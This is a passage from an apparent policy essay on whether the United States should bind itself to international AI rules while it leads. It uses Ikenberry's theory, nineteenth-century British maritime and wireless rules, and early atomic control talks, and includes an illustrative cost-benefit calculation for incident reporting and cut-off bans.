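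The political scientist John Ikenberry offers a reason for a strong state to limit itself that does not depend entirely on its later decline. In *After Victory* (2000), he writes that a state that has just won a great war can dominate the others, go home and leave them to their quarrels, or use its temporary advantage to build an order that they will accept. To build that order, it has to convince weaker states that it will neither bully nor abandon them. It does so by joining institutions that limit its own later choices, which is called self-binding. In exchange, the weaker states commit to arrangements that suit the leader and may last after its advantage has shrunk.

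Ikenberry compares such an order to a domestic constitution, because both "limit the returns to power". The loser of an election accepts defeat partly because the winner cannot use one victory to make itself unbeatable. In his view, the United States did something similar after 1945 by building alliances and economic institutions with Western Europe and Japan. These survived the end of the Cold War, although many scholars had expected the allies to drift apart or turn against such a powerful partner.

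A leading country can benefit from binding itself to rules while it is still strong, because allies who trust it stop looking for alternatives. Ikenberry's theory therefore strengthens the case for an American promise not to cut off foreign users. If European companies believed the promise, more of them would build on American models today, and the United States would benefit even if China never caught up.

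In *The Problem of International Order Revisited* (2001), Schweller, another political scientist, praises the book as a "hugely successful first step" but doubts that interlocking institutions really limit a dominant state's power. The doubt is reasonable, since a state strong enough to build an institution may be strong enough to ignore it. Ikenberry acknowledges that the United States tried to bind others while leaving itself as free as possible. If institutions cannot bind the strongest state, the United States would give up little today by promising to follow rules for AI, because it could break the promise when it liked, but the promise would be almost worthless later, because China could do the same if it became the stronger state.

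The theory is also a poor fit for China. Ikenberry thinks democracies are much better at binding themselves, because outsiders can see how they reach decisions and can lobby them. He thinks the 1815 settlement had limited success largely because most of the governments involved were not democratic. Glaser (2019) makes the broader objection that the idea of a liberal international order explains relations among the order's members but explains little about their relations with states outside it.

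China would also need a reason to sign. Ikenberry notes that weaker states that expect the leader to decline might prefer to wait for a better deal. He argues that they accept a deal now because they fear being dominated while they wait. That fear is real in Beijing, which worried in 2026 about American hacking tools it could not obtain. But China is strong enough to tolerate waiting, and an agreement on equal terms would become less attractive to it each year its position improved. An American government that wants such an agreement will probably get more for its restraint while China is still behind.

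Ikenberry's theory therefore supports American promises to allies better than it supports a bargain with China. But a promise made only by the United States and its allies would not protect Americans against a Chinese supplier.

### Whether accepting it would cost the lead

The Melians asked to remain neutral and friendly to Athens. The Athenian envoys replied that Athens's subjects would take Melos's independence as proof of weakness, so leniency would put the empire at risk. On this view, a leading power that shows restraint helps bring about the decline it was trying to protect itself against.

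According to an essay in Russia in Global Affairs, a declining leader can in theory keep the peace with a growing challenger by giving up influence until the challenger's prestige matches its power. This rarely works, partly because the challenger's legitimate demands often threaten the vital interests of the leader and its allies, and partly because the challenger also makes illegitimate demands. An American concession on AI could similarly give China more capability without ending its complaints.

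The objection holds against a duty to sell China the best chips or to give its developers unlimited access to American models, because such a rule would help end the American lead and no later protection would make up for that loss. Rules that only restrict how a state uses its advantage are different, because they don't require the state to give it up. For example, a rival would learn very little about how to build a model from a promised explanation of why one had gone offline.

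A leading state can also weaken itself by refusing restraint. The Melians asked the Athenian envoys how Athens could avoid making enemies of every neutral state that saw what happened to Melos and expected to be next. The envoys replied that mainland Greeks worried them less than islanders did. Within a few years many of Athens's subjects had rebelled, though mainly because a disastrous expedition to Sicily had made rebellion look possible. Thucydides gives no good reason to think that mercy at Melos would have kept them loyal.

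The modern evidence is a little better, since both American control of GPS and the June order led allies to look for alternatives. A rule on cut-offs could therefore strengthen or weaken the American lead. Washington would lose a weapon, but fewer customers would have a reason to leave. The net effect depends on how far the rule keeps out distillation and how many customers trust it.

### An illustrative calculation

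Whether a rule is worth its price can be put as a sum. Suppose that the rule costs a state c each year while it is stronger and saves it b each year while it is weaker, if the rival complies. The probability of compliance is q. Let s be the share of the rule's lifetime that the state spends as the weaker side, counting later years for less because people usually value a distant benefit less than an immediate one. The average yearly cost is then (1 − s)c and the average expected saving is sqb. The rule pays when

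sqb > (1 − s)c, which is the same as s > c/(c + qb).

With illustrative values of c = 1, b = 3 and q = 0.5, the state gains three times as much from the rule in a weak year as it loses in a strong one, but the rival has only an even chance of keeping the rule. The threshold is 1/(1 + 1.5) = 0.40. If the state loses its lead after ten years of a twenty-year rule, it is the weaker side for half of the rule's lifetime. At a discount rate of 5 per cent a year, that later half counts for only 0.38 of the total, so the rule falls just short of the threshold.

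If the rival were certain to comply, q would be 1 and the threshold would fall to 0.25, so the rule would pass easily. In this example, the rule breaks even at a compliance probability of about 54 per cent.

The ten-year date is also a guess. The table below covers other dates and a constant yearly risk of losing the lead for good.

| When the state loses its lead | Discounted share of time spent weaker | Even chance of compliance (threshold 0.40) | Certain compliance (threshold 0.25) |
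|---|---|---|---|
| After 10 years of a 20-year rule | 0.38 | Fails | Pays |
| After 9 years of a 20-year rule | 0.43 | Pays | Pays |
| After 10 years of a 40-year rule | 0.55 | Pays | Pays |
| 1% risk each year, 20-year rule | 0.08 | Fails | Fails |
| 5% risk each year, 20-year rule | 0.34 | Fails | Pays |
| 20% risk each year, 20-year rule | 0.74 | Pays | Pays |

Moving the loss of the lead forward by one year reverses the result, so differences in the second decimal place are not a sound basis for policy. The larger differences are more informative. A rule that lasts forty years does much better than one that lasts twenty, which agrees with Brennan and Buchanan's point about long-lived rules. If the risk of losing the lead is only 1 per cent a year, this rule is not worth having even if China complies perfectly.

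The calculation treats the state as a single person with a steady view of the future. But a president with two years left in office would face the rule's disadvantages, while a later president would get the protection. Stephenson's model has the same weakness because it depends on parties caring about what happens to them after they lose. A rule with some immediate benefit therefore has a much better chance of adoption than one that helps only after a reversal.

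### Incident reporting

A duty to report serious AI incidents to the other government would do well on this test. The stronger side gives up some secrecy, because a warning can reveal what its models are able to do. The weaker side gains time to protect its banks and telephone networks. If a country loses a tenth as much from reporting in a strong year as it gains in a weak one (c = 0.1 and b = 1), and the chance of compliance is even, the threshold is about 0.17, far below the 0.38 of the original example. The rule would still be worthwhile, though only just, if the chance of Chinese compliance were one in five.

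The channel that Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 does not define an incident, and until it does, low compliance is a realistic worry. A precise definition would make Beijing more likely to comply later, but it would also require Washington to report more now, and American officials would notice that burden immediately.

The calculation also leaves out that Chinese incident reports would be useful to Americans even before any reversal. If those warnings are worth more than the secrecy Washington gives up, the rule benefits the United States from the first year, and the argument about decline is unnecessary. Incident reporting also gives China little help in catching up, provided that reports describe the danger and leave out the method.

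### A ban on cutting off foreign users

The ban is harder to justify. Washington would give up both a safety remedy and a bargaining chip, and the later benefit is less certain than the calculation assumed, because American users might not depend on Chinese models even if China were ahead. If there were a 50 percent chance that they did, the expected saving in a weak year would fall from 3 to 1.5. The threshold would then be 0.57 with an even chance of Chinese compliance and 0.40 with certain compliance. If the United States lost its lead after ten of the twenty years, the ban would not be justified in either case.

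One advantage of the ban is that Beijing could not break it in secret, because customers know within minutes when a model goes offline. But Beijing would be most tempted to break it in a crisis over Taiwan, when it would care least about its reputation with American customers and they would most need the protection.

An exception for dangerous models lowers the cost, but it can lower the benefit by the same proportion. If it let Washington avoid half the cost today and let Beijing withhold half the protection later, c and b would both halve and the threshold would not change. An exception improves the bargain only if it is easier to use for real dangers than for political pressure. Requiring outside testers to confirm the danger within a few weeks would help, although the two governments would have to agree on the testers in advance.

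The ban is most likely to be worthwhile if it brings the kind of immediate return that Ikenberry describes. If a believable promise kept enough foreign customers with American suppliers to reduce the ban's net cost from 1 to 0.4 a year, with the saving at 1.5 and an even chance of compliance, the threshold would be about 0.35 and the ban would be narrowly worthwhile. A country that sells AI to half the world may find such a reduction plausible. Washington could test this at low cost by first promising allies notice of any cut-off and reasons for it, while keeping emergency powers for confirmed dangers. It could then offer China the same terms in a treaty. If China accepted and later cut off American hospitals, they would at least have time to change suppliers.

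## Britain's rules for neutral shipping and wireless telegraphy

Britain had the world's strongest navy from 1815 until the First World War, and around 1900 a British company led the world in wireless telegraphy. In both fields, other countries wanted rules to limit how Britain could use its lead. British governments accepted some and rejected others. Britain and several of the countries it had bargained with later found their interests in these rules reversed.

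### The Declaration of Paris

A country at war could lawfully capture its enemy's merchant ships. Britain had long claimed the right to stop neutral ships too and take any enemy goods they carried, which angered neutral traders, especially the Americans. Countries with small navies relied on privateers, which were private ships with a government licence to raid enemy trade and which kept most of what they captured.

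Britain and France gave up both practices for the length of the Crimean War against Russia, partly to avoid a quarrel with the United States. When the war ended, they and five other powers made the change permanent. The text of 16 April 1856, ICRC's *Declaration Respecting Maritime Law*, has four rules:

- Privateering is abolished.
- Enemy goods on a neutral ship are safe from capture, unless they are contraband, meaning goods such as weapons that help the enemy to fight.
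- Neutral goods on an enemy ship are safe too, with the same exception.
- A blockade is binding only if the blockading force is strong enough to prevent access to the coast.

A state had to accept all four rules or none, and they applied only between states that had accepted them.

Britain thus gave up a right that its navy was best placed to use. Lemnitzer (2013), in *'That Moral League of Nations against the United States'*, explains this as a deal in which Britain accepted wider rights for neutrals in return for a ban on privateering, on which the United States would have relied in any war between them. Even a state that refused to sign would find privateering difficult, because its privateers could no longer enter most of the world's ports. British leaders expected to keep the strongest navy, so they had less need of privateers than states with weaker navies did.

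The American government understood this. President Franklin Pierce had already rejected a similar proposal in 1854 because it would favour countries with large navies, according to Crawford, a historian at the US Naval History and Heritage Command. The United States had many merchant ships and few warships, and Pierce thought a large standing navy expensive and dangerous to liberty. In July 1856 his secretary of state, William Marcy, offered to sign the Declaration if it also banned warships from capturing private property other than contraband. France, Prussia and others liked the idea, but Britain did not, because it would have left its navy, the strongest, with little to capture.

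Marcy was right to refuse a rule that took away only the weaker side's weapon. Some people in Britain thought their government had made a bad bargain. The Spectator's *Mr Marcy on Privateering*, published that August, complained that Britain had given up privateers against countries whose privateers it did not fear, and had gained nothing against the United States, the only country whose privateers it feared.

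### The American change of mind

Five years later the United States was the stronger naval power in a civil war. On 17 April 1861 Jefferson Davis, president of the seceded Southern states, the Confederacy, invited privateers to attack Northern trade. A week later the American secretary of state, William Seward, told American ministers in Europe that they could sign the Declaration without Marcy's amendment. Its ban on privateering, which would have weakened the United States against Britain, would now protect Northern merchants from the South.

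The British foreign secretary, Lord Russell, was willing to make the agreement. But Britain's declaration of neutrality in May had recognised the Confederacy's right to fight at sea, while Seward regarded Southern privateers as pirates. In August Russell proposed adding a statement that the agreement would have no bearing, "direct or indirect", on the American conflict. France insisted on the same condition, as the American minister in Paris reported (Dayton, in *Mr. Dayton to Mr. Seward*). This removed the benefit Seward wanted, and the talks ended.

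Historians disagree about the motives. Henry Adams, whose father was the American minister in London, thought Russell wanted to keep Britain free to revive its old practices. Frederic Bancroft, Seward's biographer, thought Seward had set a trap to make Britain and France treat Southern sailors as pirates. E. D. Adams, who worked from the British archives, found no hidden purpose in Russell's conduct. *The Declaration of Paris Negotiation*, his chapter on the affair, concludes that Seward mainly wanted Europe to stop recognising the Confederacy as a lawful belligerent. In all of these accounts, the United States asked for the protection after the danger had arrived, when everyone could see who would gain from it.

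Signing the Declaration in 1856 probably wouldn't have helped much. Britain closed its ports to ships that privateers had captured, which removed most of the profit from privateering. Confederate navy warships did the worst damage to Northern trade, and the Declaration left navies free to capture enemy merchant ships. Marcy's amendment would have covered those captures, at least on paper.

The Confederacy largely kept to the other three rules because it hoped other countries would recognize its independence, according to Emerging Civil War's *Blockade, Privateering, and the 1856 Declaration of Paris* (2022). A government that wants something from other countries has a reason to follow their rules even if it never signed them.

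Some British politicians came to regret the Declaration. In 1875 the House of Commons disposed of a motion on it by 261 votes to 36, though the American minister warned Washington that the vote did not reflect the real division of opinion (Schenck, in *General Schenck to Mr. Fish*).

The ban on privateers nevertheless outlasted British naval supremacy. The United States had never signed the ban, but in 1898, when it was at war with Spain and had the better navy, it announced that it would not use privateers. It accepted the ban by treaty only in 1961, when it ratified a convention whose definition of warships excluded privateers. By then nobody had wanted a privateer for decades, so the ban's survival is weak evidence that such a rule can restrain a state that badly wants to break it.

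American policy changed much more slowly than American power grew. Around 1900 the naval strategist Alfred Mahan argued that what had been "expedient to our weakness of a century ago" no longer suited a strong country. Yet at the Hague peace conference of 1907 the American delegates still asked for Marcy's rule. Crawford dates the end of that policy to the Japanese attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

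### The *Alabama*

In the summer of 1862 the Laird shipyard near Liverpool was finishing a steamer known by its yard number, 290. The American minister, Charles Francis Adams, told Russell that the ship was meant for the Confederacy. On 23 July he supplied new evidence, including testimony from a sailor the captain had tried to recruit. The government's lawyers took until 29 July to advise detaining the ship, and it sailed that morning. It took on guns in the Azores, became the CSS *Alabama*, and captured or burned about 65 Northern merchant ships before an American warship sank it in 1864.

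American shipowners sold hundreds of vessels abroad because they feared the *Alabama* and similar raiders, and many ended up under the British flag. Britain had therefore gained from lax enforcement of its neutrality. After the war the United States demanded compensation. Charles Sumner, who chaired the Senate's foreign relations committee, argued that Britain should also pay for prolonging the war, which would have brought the bill to more than $2 billion.

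Russell had refused arbitration in the 1860s, but by 1871 a different British government was ready to accept it, along with strict rules for the future. Russia had renounced the limits on its Black Sea fleet the previous autumn, and a war with Russia seemed possible. Britain owned far more merchant ships than any other country, and Russian officers could buy raiders in American ports as easily as the Confederates had bought them in British ones. Lord Granville, the foreign secretary, had also heard from travellers and merchants about "very bitter resentment" in America over the loss of its merchant fleet.

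Under the Treaty of Washington, signed on 8 May 1871, a neutral government had three duties:

- It must use "due diligence" to stop anyone from fitting out or arming a ship in its territory if it has reasonable ground to believe that the ship will fight a country with which it is at peace. It must also try to stop a ship adapted there for war from leaving.
- It must not let either side use its ports as a base for naval operations, or to renew its military supplies or recruit men.
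- It must use due diligence over its own waters and everyone under its jurisdiction to prevent breaches of these duties.

The British government said that the duties had not been law in 1862 but let the arbitrators judge its conduct by them anyway. Russell attacked this in the House of Lords, comparing it to trying a Liverpool workman under an act of 1871 for something he had done in 1869 (Hansard, *HL Deb 12 June 1871 vol 206 cc1823-901*).

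Sir Roundell Palmer, who had been one of the government's lawyers when the *Alabama* escaped and had never wanted arbitration, gave the best answer. In a speech printed in Hansard (*HC Deb 04 August 1871 vol 208 cc886-925*), he pointed out that Britain could have been worse off if it had won the case. Americans who resented Britain could then have cited the award as proof that a neutral need not stop ships like the *Alabama*, and let them sail against British trade in the next war. A clear rule therefore protected Britain better than a favourable verdict would have, and Palmer thought that the security it gave "would go far towards repaying us" for any damages.

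On 14 September 1872 the tribunal in Geneva awarded $15.5 million in damages for ships and cargoes, according to American Foreign Relations' *Arbitration Mediation and Conciliation*. The tribunal rejected the claim for prolonging the war. The award was about £3.2 million, less than 5 per cent of the British government's annual spending, and a small price for lowering the risk to the world's largest merchant fleet.

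Palmer's speech is almost a model argument for accepting a rule that one may need later, and Britain acted on that argument while it was still the strongest power at sea. But the circumstances were unusually favourable. Parliament had already passed a law in 1870 that let the government seize suspicious ships, so the new duties required little more of British officials. The treaty also settled an old quarrel at once. Ministers could therefore vote for it without believing that Britain was in decline.

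### What became of the *Alabama* rules

As Palmer said, the rules bound only the two countries that had agreed to them. Both had promised to invite others to join. But the Geneva award held that a neutral's diligence should be "in exact proportion to the risks" facing either side in the war (*Alabama Claims Award Text*). Many in Parliament thought this far too heavy a burden. In March 1873 a member moved that the government tell the countries it invited that Britain rejected the tribunal's reading (Hansard, *HC Deb 21 March 1873 vol 214 cc1963-2055*). The invitation never went out, and in 1897 a member of Parliament was still asking about it.

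A version of the first rule became general law in 1907, when the second Hague conference required a neutral government to use "the means at its disposal" instead of "due diligence". Congress did not strengthen its own neutrality law until the First World War, later than Palmer had hoped. In 1878, when Britain and Russia nearly went to war, Russian agents bought steamers in the United States to turn into raiders. There was no war, so nobody found out whether the American government would have stopped them.

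The rule did protect British ships after 1914. The United States stayed neutral until 1917, and Germany got no raiders from American shipyards, though the Royal Navy would have made that difficult anyway. But the rule also obstructed Britain. When Bethlehem Steel agreed to build submarines for the British navy in 1914, the State Department objected, and the company arranged for a shipyard in Montreal to assemble them. In 1940, when Britain was fighting almost alone, the American attorney general advised that President Roosevelt could send Britain old destroyers but not torpedo boats still under construction, because neutrality law forbade building warships for a belligerent.

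In 1871 British ministers imagined that their country might one day be vulnerable to attacks on its merchant fleet, but not that it might need to buy warships from a neutral country.

### The Declaration of London

In 1907 governments at The Hague agreed to create an international court to hear appeals over captured ships. Britain then invited the main naval powers to London to settle the law the court would apply. The Declaration of London, dated 26 February 1909, divided cargoes into three classes. A navy could seize weapons on their way to enemy territory by any route. It could seize food and fuel only if they were going to the enemy's government or armed forces and the ship was not due to unload them at a neutral port. Cotton, rubber and metal ores were always exempt.

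The Liberal government expected Britain to be neutral in many future wars. It also had a grievance from 1904, when a Russian cruiser sank a neutral British steamer bound for Japan during the Russo-Japanese War. Britain imported more than half of its food, and some critics feared that the rules gave food shipments too little protection, since an enemy could claim that grain bound for almost any British port was meant for the army. Others feared that the rules gave them too much protection, because Germany could import food through Rotterdam and the Royal Navy could not stop it. Hansard's *HC Deb 29 June 1911 vol 27 cc574-696* (1911) records an amendment objecting that the Declaration would bind Britain for at least twelve years.

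The House of Commons passed the bill needed for the court by 172 votes to 125 in December 1911. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, assured members that this did not commit Britain to ratify the Declaration and that "if others hang back we can do the same", according to the Wanganui Chronicle's *Naval Prize Bill* (1911). A few days later the House of Lords rejected the bill by 145 to 53. The Spectator (1911) reports that Lord Selborne, who led the opposition, called it absurd that Britain should have the same voting power as a small South American state. He was exaggerating, because the convention gave judges from eight large powers permanent seats while those from smaller states took turns. His real objection was that the strongest naval power would not control the court, much as the American government objected in 2026 to a scientific panel whose findings it could not control.

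The Declaration therefore never came into force. When war broke out in August 1914, the United States asked both sides to follow it anyway. Germany agreed on condition that its enemies did too. Britain accepted it with changes that allowed the navy to seize food going to Germany through neutral ports, and in 1916 abandoned it altogether.

By then Britain was in danger from submarines, a weapon that the negotiators of 1909 had hardly considered. In February 1915 Germany announced that its submarines would sink merchant ships around the British Isles without warning. The American government proposed that Germany give up such attacks in exchange for Britain letting food through to German civilians. Germany asked for raw materials as well, and Britain refused. In April 1917 alone, submarines sank more than half a million tons of British merchant shipping. Admiral Jellicoe, the head of the Royal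 Navy, told an American admiral that Britain could not go on if the losses continued, but convoys eventually reduced them.

There is only weak evidence that Britain, as the leading power, suffered for refusing restraint. It probably lost little by rejecting the Declaration, and may have gained. The Declaration protected neutral ships, but much of Britain's food came in British ships, which Germany could capture under any version of the law. Submarines were also too small to take a captured crew on board and too fragile to approach an armed merchant ship on the surface, so German commanders had strong reasons to ignore the older rules whatever Britain did. The blockade, meanwhile, seriously harmed the German war economy.

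The United States changed its position on neutral trade more often than Britain did. During the Civil War, its navy seized British cargoes bound for neutral ports because the goods were meant for the South, and its courts upheld the seizures. When American exporters complained of similar seizures in 1915, the British government cited those judgments in reply. After entering the war against Germany in 1917, the United States began to refuse export licences for goods that neutral countries near Germany might pass on to the Germans.

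### Marconi's closed network

Guglielmo Marconi's British company sold shipowners a service that included wireless equipment and one of its own operators. The operator could not exchange ordinary messages with a ship or coast station that used another maker's equipment. The company had more coast stations than anyone else, so a shipowner who bought a German set had few stations to communicate with. In 1902, according to one story, a Marconi station refused a message from the German emperor's brother because the liner he was on carried a rival system.

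The barrier was commercial rather than technical, since one maker's receiver could pick up another's signals. But the company had a case, because it had paid for the stations, and without the barrier, competitors that had built none could have offered their customers the use of them.

Britain already dominated the undersea telegraph cables, and the introduction to North American Review's *The International Preliminary Conference to Formulate Regulations Governing Wireless Telegraphy* (1903) explains that a British monopoly in radio would also have been a military threat to Germany. In August 1903 Germany brought nine countries together in Berlin. Its delegate attacked the Marconi company directly and warned of "une guerre de tous contre tous", a war of all against all, according to a library record of the ITU, now the UN's telecommunications agency. Britain and Italy led the opposition, but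 the conference still drafted a protocol containing the main principle, that coast stations would have to exchange messages with ships regardless of their wireless system, as Hopkins and Bond record in *International Wireless Telegraphy Conference*.

A larger conference met in Berlin in 1906 to turn the principle into a treaty. Marconi's exclusive contracts were again the main difficulty. According to the American ambassador, Britain persuaded the other countries to accept the article on interconnection in principle but to postpone the vote until they had dealt with everything else (Tower, in *Ambassador Tower to the Secretary of State*). The final convention required coast stations and ships to exchange messages whatever equipment they used. Britain signed after obtaining the right to exempt some of its stations, but did not join an additional agreement covering messages between ships.

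The Marconi companies also had a separate contract with the British government, preserved by the Public Record Office. In it, they agreed to follow all but one article of the Berlin rules in Britain and on British ships if the government required it.

Britain gave way while Marconi was still the leading firm. The company had strong patents and the most stations, so British officials had good reason to expect it to stay ahead. But Marconi's lead did not give Britain control over foreign coasts. Any government could refuse a licence to a company that would not connect with other companies, and a wireless service across the Atlantic was useless without a station at the other end. Britain also needed other countries' cooperation to stop stations from drowning out each other's signals.

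### From refusing to being refused

The Marconi company soon had less reason to resist. Telefunken, which German firms had formed in 1903 with their government's encouragement, became a serious competitor with stations of its own. In 1911 the two companies set up a joint business to run the wireless service on German ships, and in 1912 they settled their patent disputes. The sinking of the *Titanic* that April showed how much could depend on which ships heard a distress call. A conference in London that summer extended the duty of interconnection to messages between ships.

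By then the rule was useful to Marconi's own customers. A British ship off the German coast could use a Telefunken station that might have refused it under the old system of closed networks. Unlike the rules on contraband, this one gave almost everyone a small daily benefit, which grew with each new station, and a company that broke it would have cut off its own customers. The rule survived Marconi's decline, and the ITU's convention still contains a version of it.

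In 1919 Marconi tried to buy powerful new transmitters, called Alexanderson alternators, from General Electric in the United States, and asked for exclusive rights to them. American naval officers feared British control of long-distance radio and persuaded General Electric to refuse. That autumn General Electric founded the Radio Corporation of America, which took over Marconi's American business. This left Marconi, which had once refused other people's messages, unable to buy the equipment it needed. The Berlin convention did not help, because it covered the exchange of messages but not the sale of transmitters.

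### Where the comparison with AI fails

Britain was neutral in some wars and a belligerent in others, so its officials dealt with maritime law from both sides every few years, even when its naval strength had not changed. They could see why a neutral should have rights without imagining their country's decline. The United States and China do not alternate between roles in this way, so the case for a ban on cutting off foreign users of AI has to rest on a much less familiar danger than the one that persuaded Palmer.

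Interconnection also burdened Marconi much less than a duty of access would burden an AI developer. The company had to pass on messages, but it kept its designs. A developer that must keep serving foreign customers exposes itself to distillation. And unlike a wireless network, a bank's AI model does not usually work better because another bank has the same one. The nearest equivalent to the wireless rule is a common interface that lets customers change suppliers, or lets AI agents from different companies deal with one another. If agents start negotiating and trading on people's behalf, a developer whose agents refused to deal with a rival's would be much like Marconi in 1903.

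Chips are more like ships, because the seller cannot take them back after delivery. But the *Alabama* rules required governments to stop certain deliveries, and no British rule in either field obliged anyone to sell. The rules therefore set no precedent for a Chinese right to buy American chips, and the events of 1919 are closer to a precedent for the American controls.

Dangerous AI models are a better parallel to the *Alabama*. Two governments could each promise to use due diligence to stop companies under their jurisdiction from releasing a model that either government has reasonable ground to believe will be used to attack the other country. Officials would then have to decide whether the evidence was good enough, as Russell's lawyers did over six days. They would have less room for error, though. It is much harder to prove which model helped with an attack than which ship burned a cargo.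 The American navy took almost two years to find and sink the *Alabama*, but nobody can recall an open-weight model after thousands of people have copied it, so governments would have to exercise that diligence before release.

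## The American atomic monopoly and the world trade court

In 1945 the United States was the only country with an atomic bomb, and over the next year it tried and failed to agree on rules for the weapon with the Soviet Union, the rival most likely to build one. Half a century later, the United States was the strongest trading country, and it persuaded other governments to set up a trade appeals court whose rulings would bind every member, but it brought that court to a halt in 2019.

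### Guessing the date of the Soviet bomb

The American atomic monopoly lasted from the first test in New Mexico on 16 July 1945 to the Soviet test of 29 August 1949. Nearly everyone who tried to predict its end expected it to last longer. The forecasts below come from two histories, Gordin's *How Long Until Armageddon?* and Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005).

| Date of forecast | Forecaster | First Soviet bomb |
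|---|---|---|
| September 1945 | General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, which built the American bomb | 1952 to 1955, at a normal peacetime pace |
| October 1945 | Groves | 1950 to 1965 |
| October 1945 | Leo Szilard, physicist | about 1951 |
| November 1945 | Groves | 1960 to 1965, if the Soviets worked in complete secrecy |
| 1946 | Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | about 1951 |
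| October 1946 | The CIA's forerunner | 1950 to 1953 |
| December 1947 | CIA | almost certainly not before 1951, and probably not before 1953 |
| May 1948 | Arthur Compton, physicist | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps not before 1970 |
| July 1948 | CIA | mid-1950 at the earliest, most probably mid-1953 |

The CIA repeated its last forecast on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet atomic test. Steury notes that the agency's forecasts became more precise but less accurate as its analysts did more work. President Truman thought the Soviets would never build an atomic bomb, according to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who ran American wartime science, had made a better estimate in 1944, earlier than any in the table. They expected the American lead to last three or four years, as *The Manhattan Project* recounts.

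The forecasters disagreed about what made a bomb hard to build. Many of the physicists had met their Soviet colleagues before the war and thought they could solve the scientific problems. Groves, an engineer who had built the Pentagon, thought the hard part was the factories, and he asked American industrialists how long the Soviets would need to copy them. According to Houghton, a DuPont official told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough to build one of these things". A Union Carbide vice president estimated that one type of uranium plant would take them at least ten years without American knowledge.

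Groves also had a secret reason for confidence. That December he reported that an Anglo-American buying agency he chaired controlled 97 per cent of the uranium output of the countries then producing it (Groves (1945), in *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves) to the Chairman*). But this figure covered only working mines, not undiscovered uranium in Soviet territory. Most of the physicists didn't know about the near-monopoly, so it could not mislead them.

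The same assumption led the intelligence analysts to reject their best evidence. In January 1947 a source at a chemical works in Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the works was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month. The United States made three to five tons a year. Calcium that pure, in such quantities, had no use except in refining uranium, and 30 tons was enough to produce up to 60 tons of uranium a month. The analysts calculated that this pointed to two large plutonium reactors, but concluded that the Soviets could not be running such a programme because pre-war geological surveys showed too little ore to supply it. The Soviets were already mining usable low-grade ore in the Urals.

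The analysts also based their timetable on the American project. It didn't account for captured German scientists, the information Soviet spies had taken from the Manhattan Project, or the advantage of knowing that a bomb would work. Gordin adds that Stalin could make an impoverished country pay for the bomb and strip factories from Eastern Europe without fear of unrest. He also thinks the physicists were partly lucky, since the shortages Groves worried about slowed the Soviets more than the physics did.

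Estimates of China's progress in AI likewise start from the supply of a scarce input, in this case chips, and China has reason to hide how many it has. Epoch AI's estimate of smuggled chips at least gives a wide range. Gordin thinks the Soviet bomb was easier to predict than advanced AI is, because Americans had only one adversary to watch and already knew every detail of the technology.

### Stimson's direct approach

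Henry Stimson, the secretary of war, thought the date of the Soviet bomb mattered less than relations between the two countries when it came. In his *Memorandum by the Secretary of War (Stimson) to President Truman* of 11 September 1945, he put the date between four and twenty years away. The lower figure was right to within two weeks. He proposed that the United States consult Britain and then take an offer straight to Moscow:

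- The three countries would stop making and improving atomic bombs.
- The United States would impound the bombs it had, if all three promised never to use one without the consent of the other two.
- They might share later discoveries about the peaceful uses of atomic energy.

At the Potsdam conference in July, Stimson had asked Truman whether it was safe to share the bomb with a police state. He now thought that demanding more freedom for Soviet citizens first would only cause resentment. He also advised against starting at the United Nations, because he expected Moscow to pay little attention to a debate among many small countries. He thought the worst course was to keep negotiating about other matters with "this weapon rather ostentatiously on our hip", because this would drive the Soviets to build their own as fast as they could.

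Stimson admitted that he was gambling on Soviet good faith, and that the Soviets might get the bomb a little sooner as a result. His memorandum mentions no inspectors. He argued that the American monopoly would end, that Americans would then need an agreement, and that they would find it harder to get one from a government they had spent years threatening. He did not argue that the United States would become the weaker side.

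Truman discussed the proposal with his cabinet on 21 September. Stimson's successor, Robert Patterson, supported it in writing (Patterson, in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of War (Patterson) to President Truman*). But Truman and his secretary of state, James Byrnes, preferred Vannevar Bush's plan to negotiate through the United Nations. According to a history by OSTI, an office of the US Energy Department, this spared them from dealing directly with the Soviets on substantive matters for the time being.

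### The Baruch Plan

The State Department then asked a group of advisers, including the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, how international control might work. Their study of March 1946, *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, assumes that the American monopoly could not last. It warns that the advantage "will disappear and the situation may be reversed", because a democracy reluctant to start wars would be badly placed in a world where surprise atomic attack was possible.

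The advisers rejected a simple ban enforced by inspectors. Making fuel for power stations and making explosives for bombs involve many of the same steps, so inspectors would have to monitor the whole process, and a single plant would need about 300 of them. The advisers proposed instead that an international authority own the uranium and run the dangerous plants. This would make inspection much easier, since any such plant in national hands would be a violation, whatever its stated purpose.

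Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the UN Atomic Energy Commission. Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, kept most of the advisers' design:

- An International Atomic Development Authority would own or manage every potentially dangerous activity, beginning with raw materials, and would license and inspect the rest.
- It alone could do research on atomic explosives.
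- Countries that broke the rules would face swift and certain punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto.
- The system would start in stages. Once it was working properly, the United States would stop making bombs, dispose of those it had and give the Authority its full knowledge of how to produce atomic energy.

Baruch added the punishments and the end of the veto. The earlier report had deliberately left out enforcement to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union, according to OSTI's *international control*.

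Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order. Governments would first ban atomic bombs and destroy all existing ones within three months, then discuss controls. According to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, told the General Assembly in October that the Baruch Plan was a device for keeping the American monopoly.

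He had a point, because the Soviet Union would have had to open its territory to foreign geologists and hand over its uranium near the start, while the United States kept its bombs until near the end. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* had assured Americans that if the arrangement broke down halfway, they would still be "in a favorable position", since the existing plants would be on American soil. Even after the last stage, American engineers, unlike Soviet ones, would have had experience building bombs.

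Gromyko's proposal was just as one-sided. The United States would have destroyed its bombs in return for a promise, and Moscow could have vetoed any punishment for breaking it. In November Stalin approved an offer of permanent inspection, but only within the Security Council, where he had a veto. The commission endorsed the American proposals in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council prevented them from taking effect.

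### Whether any offer could have succeeded

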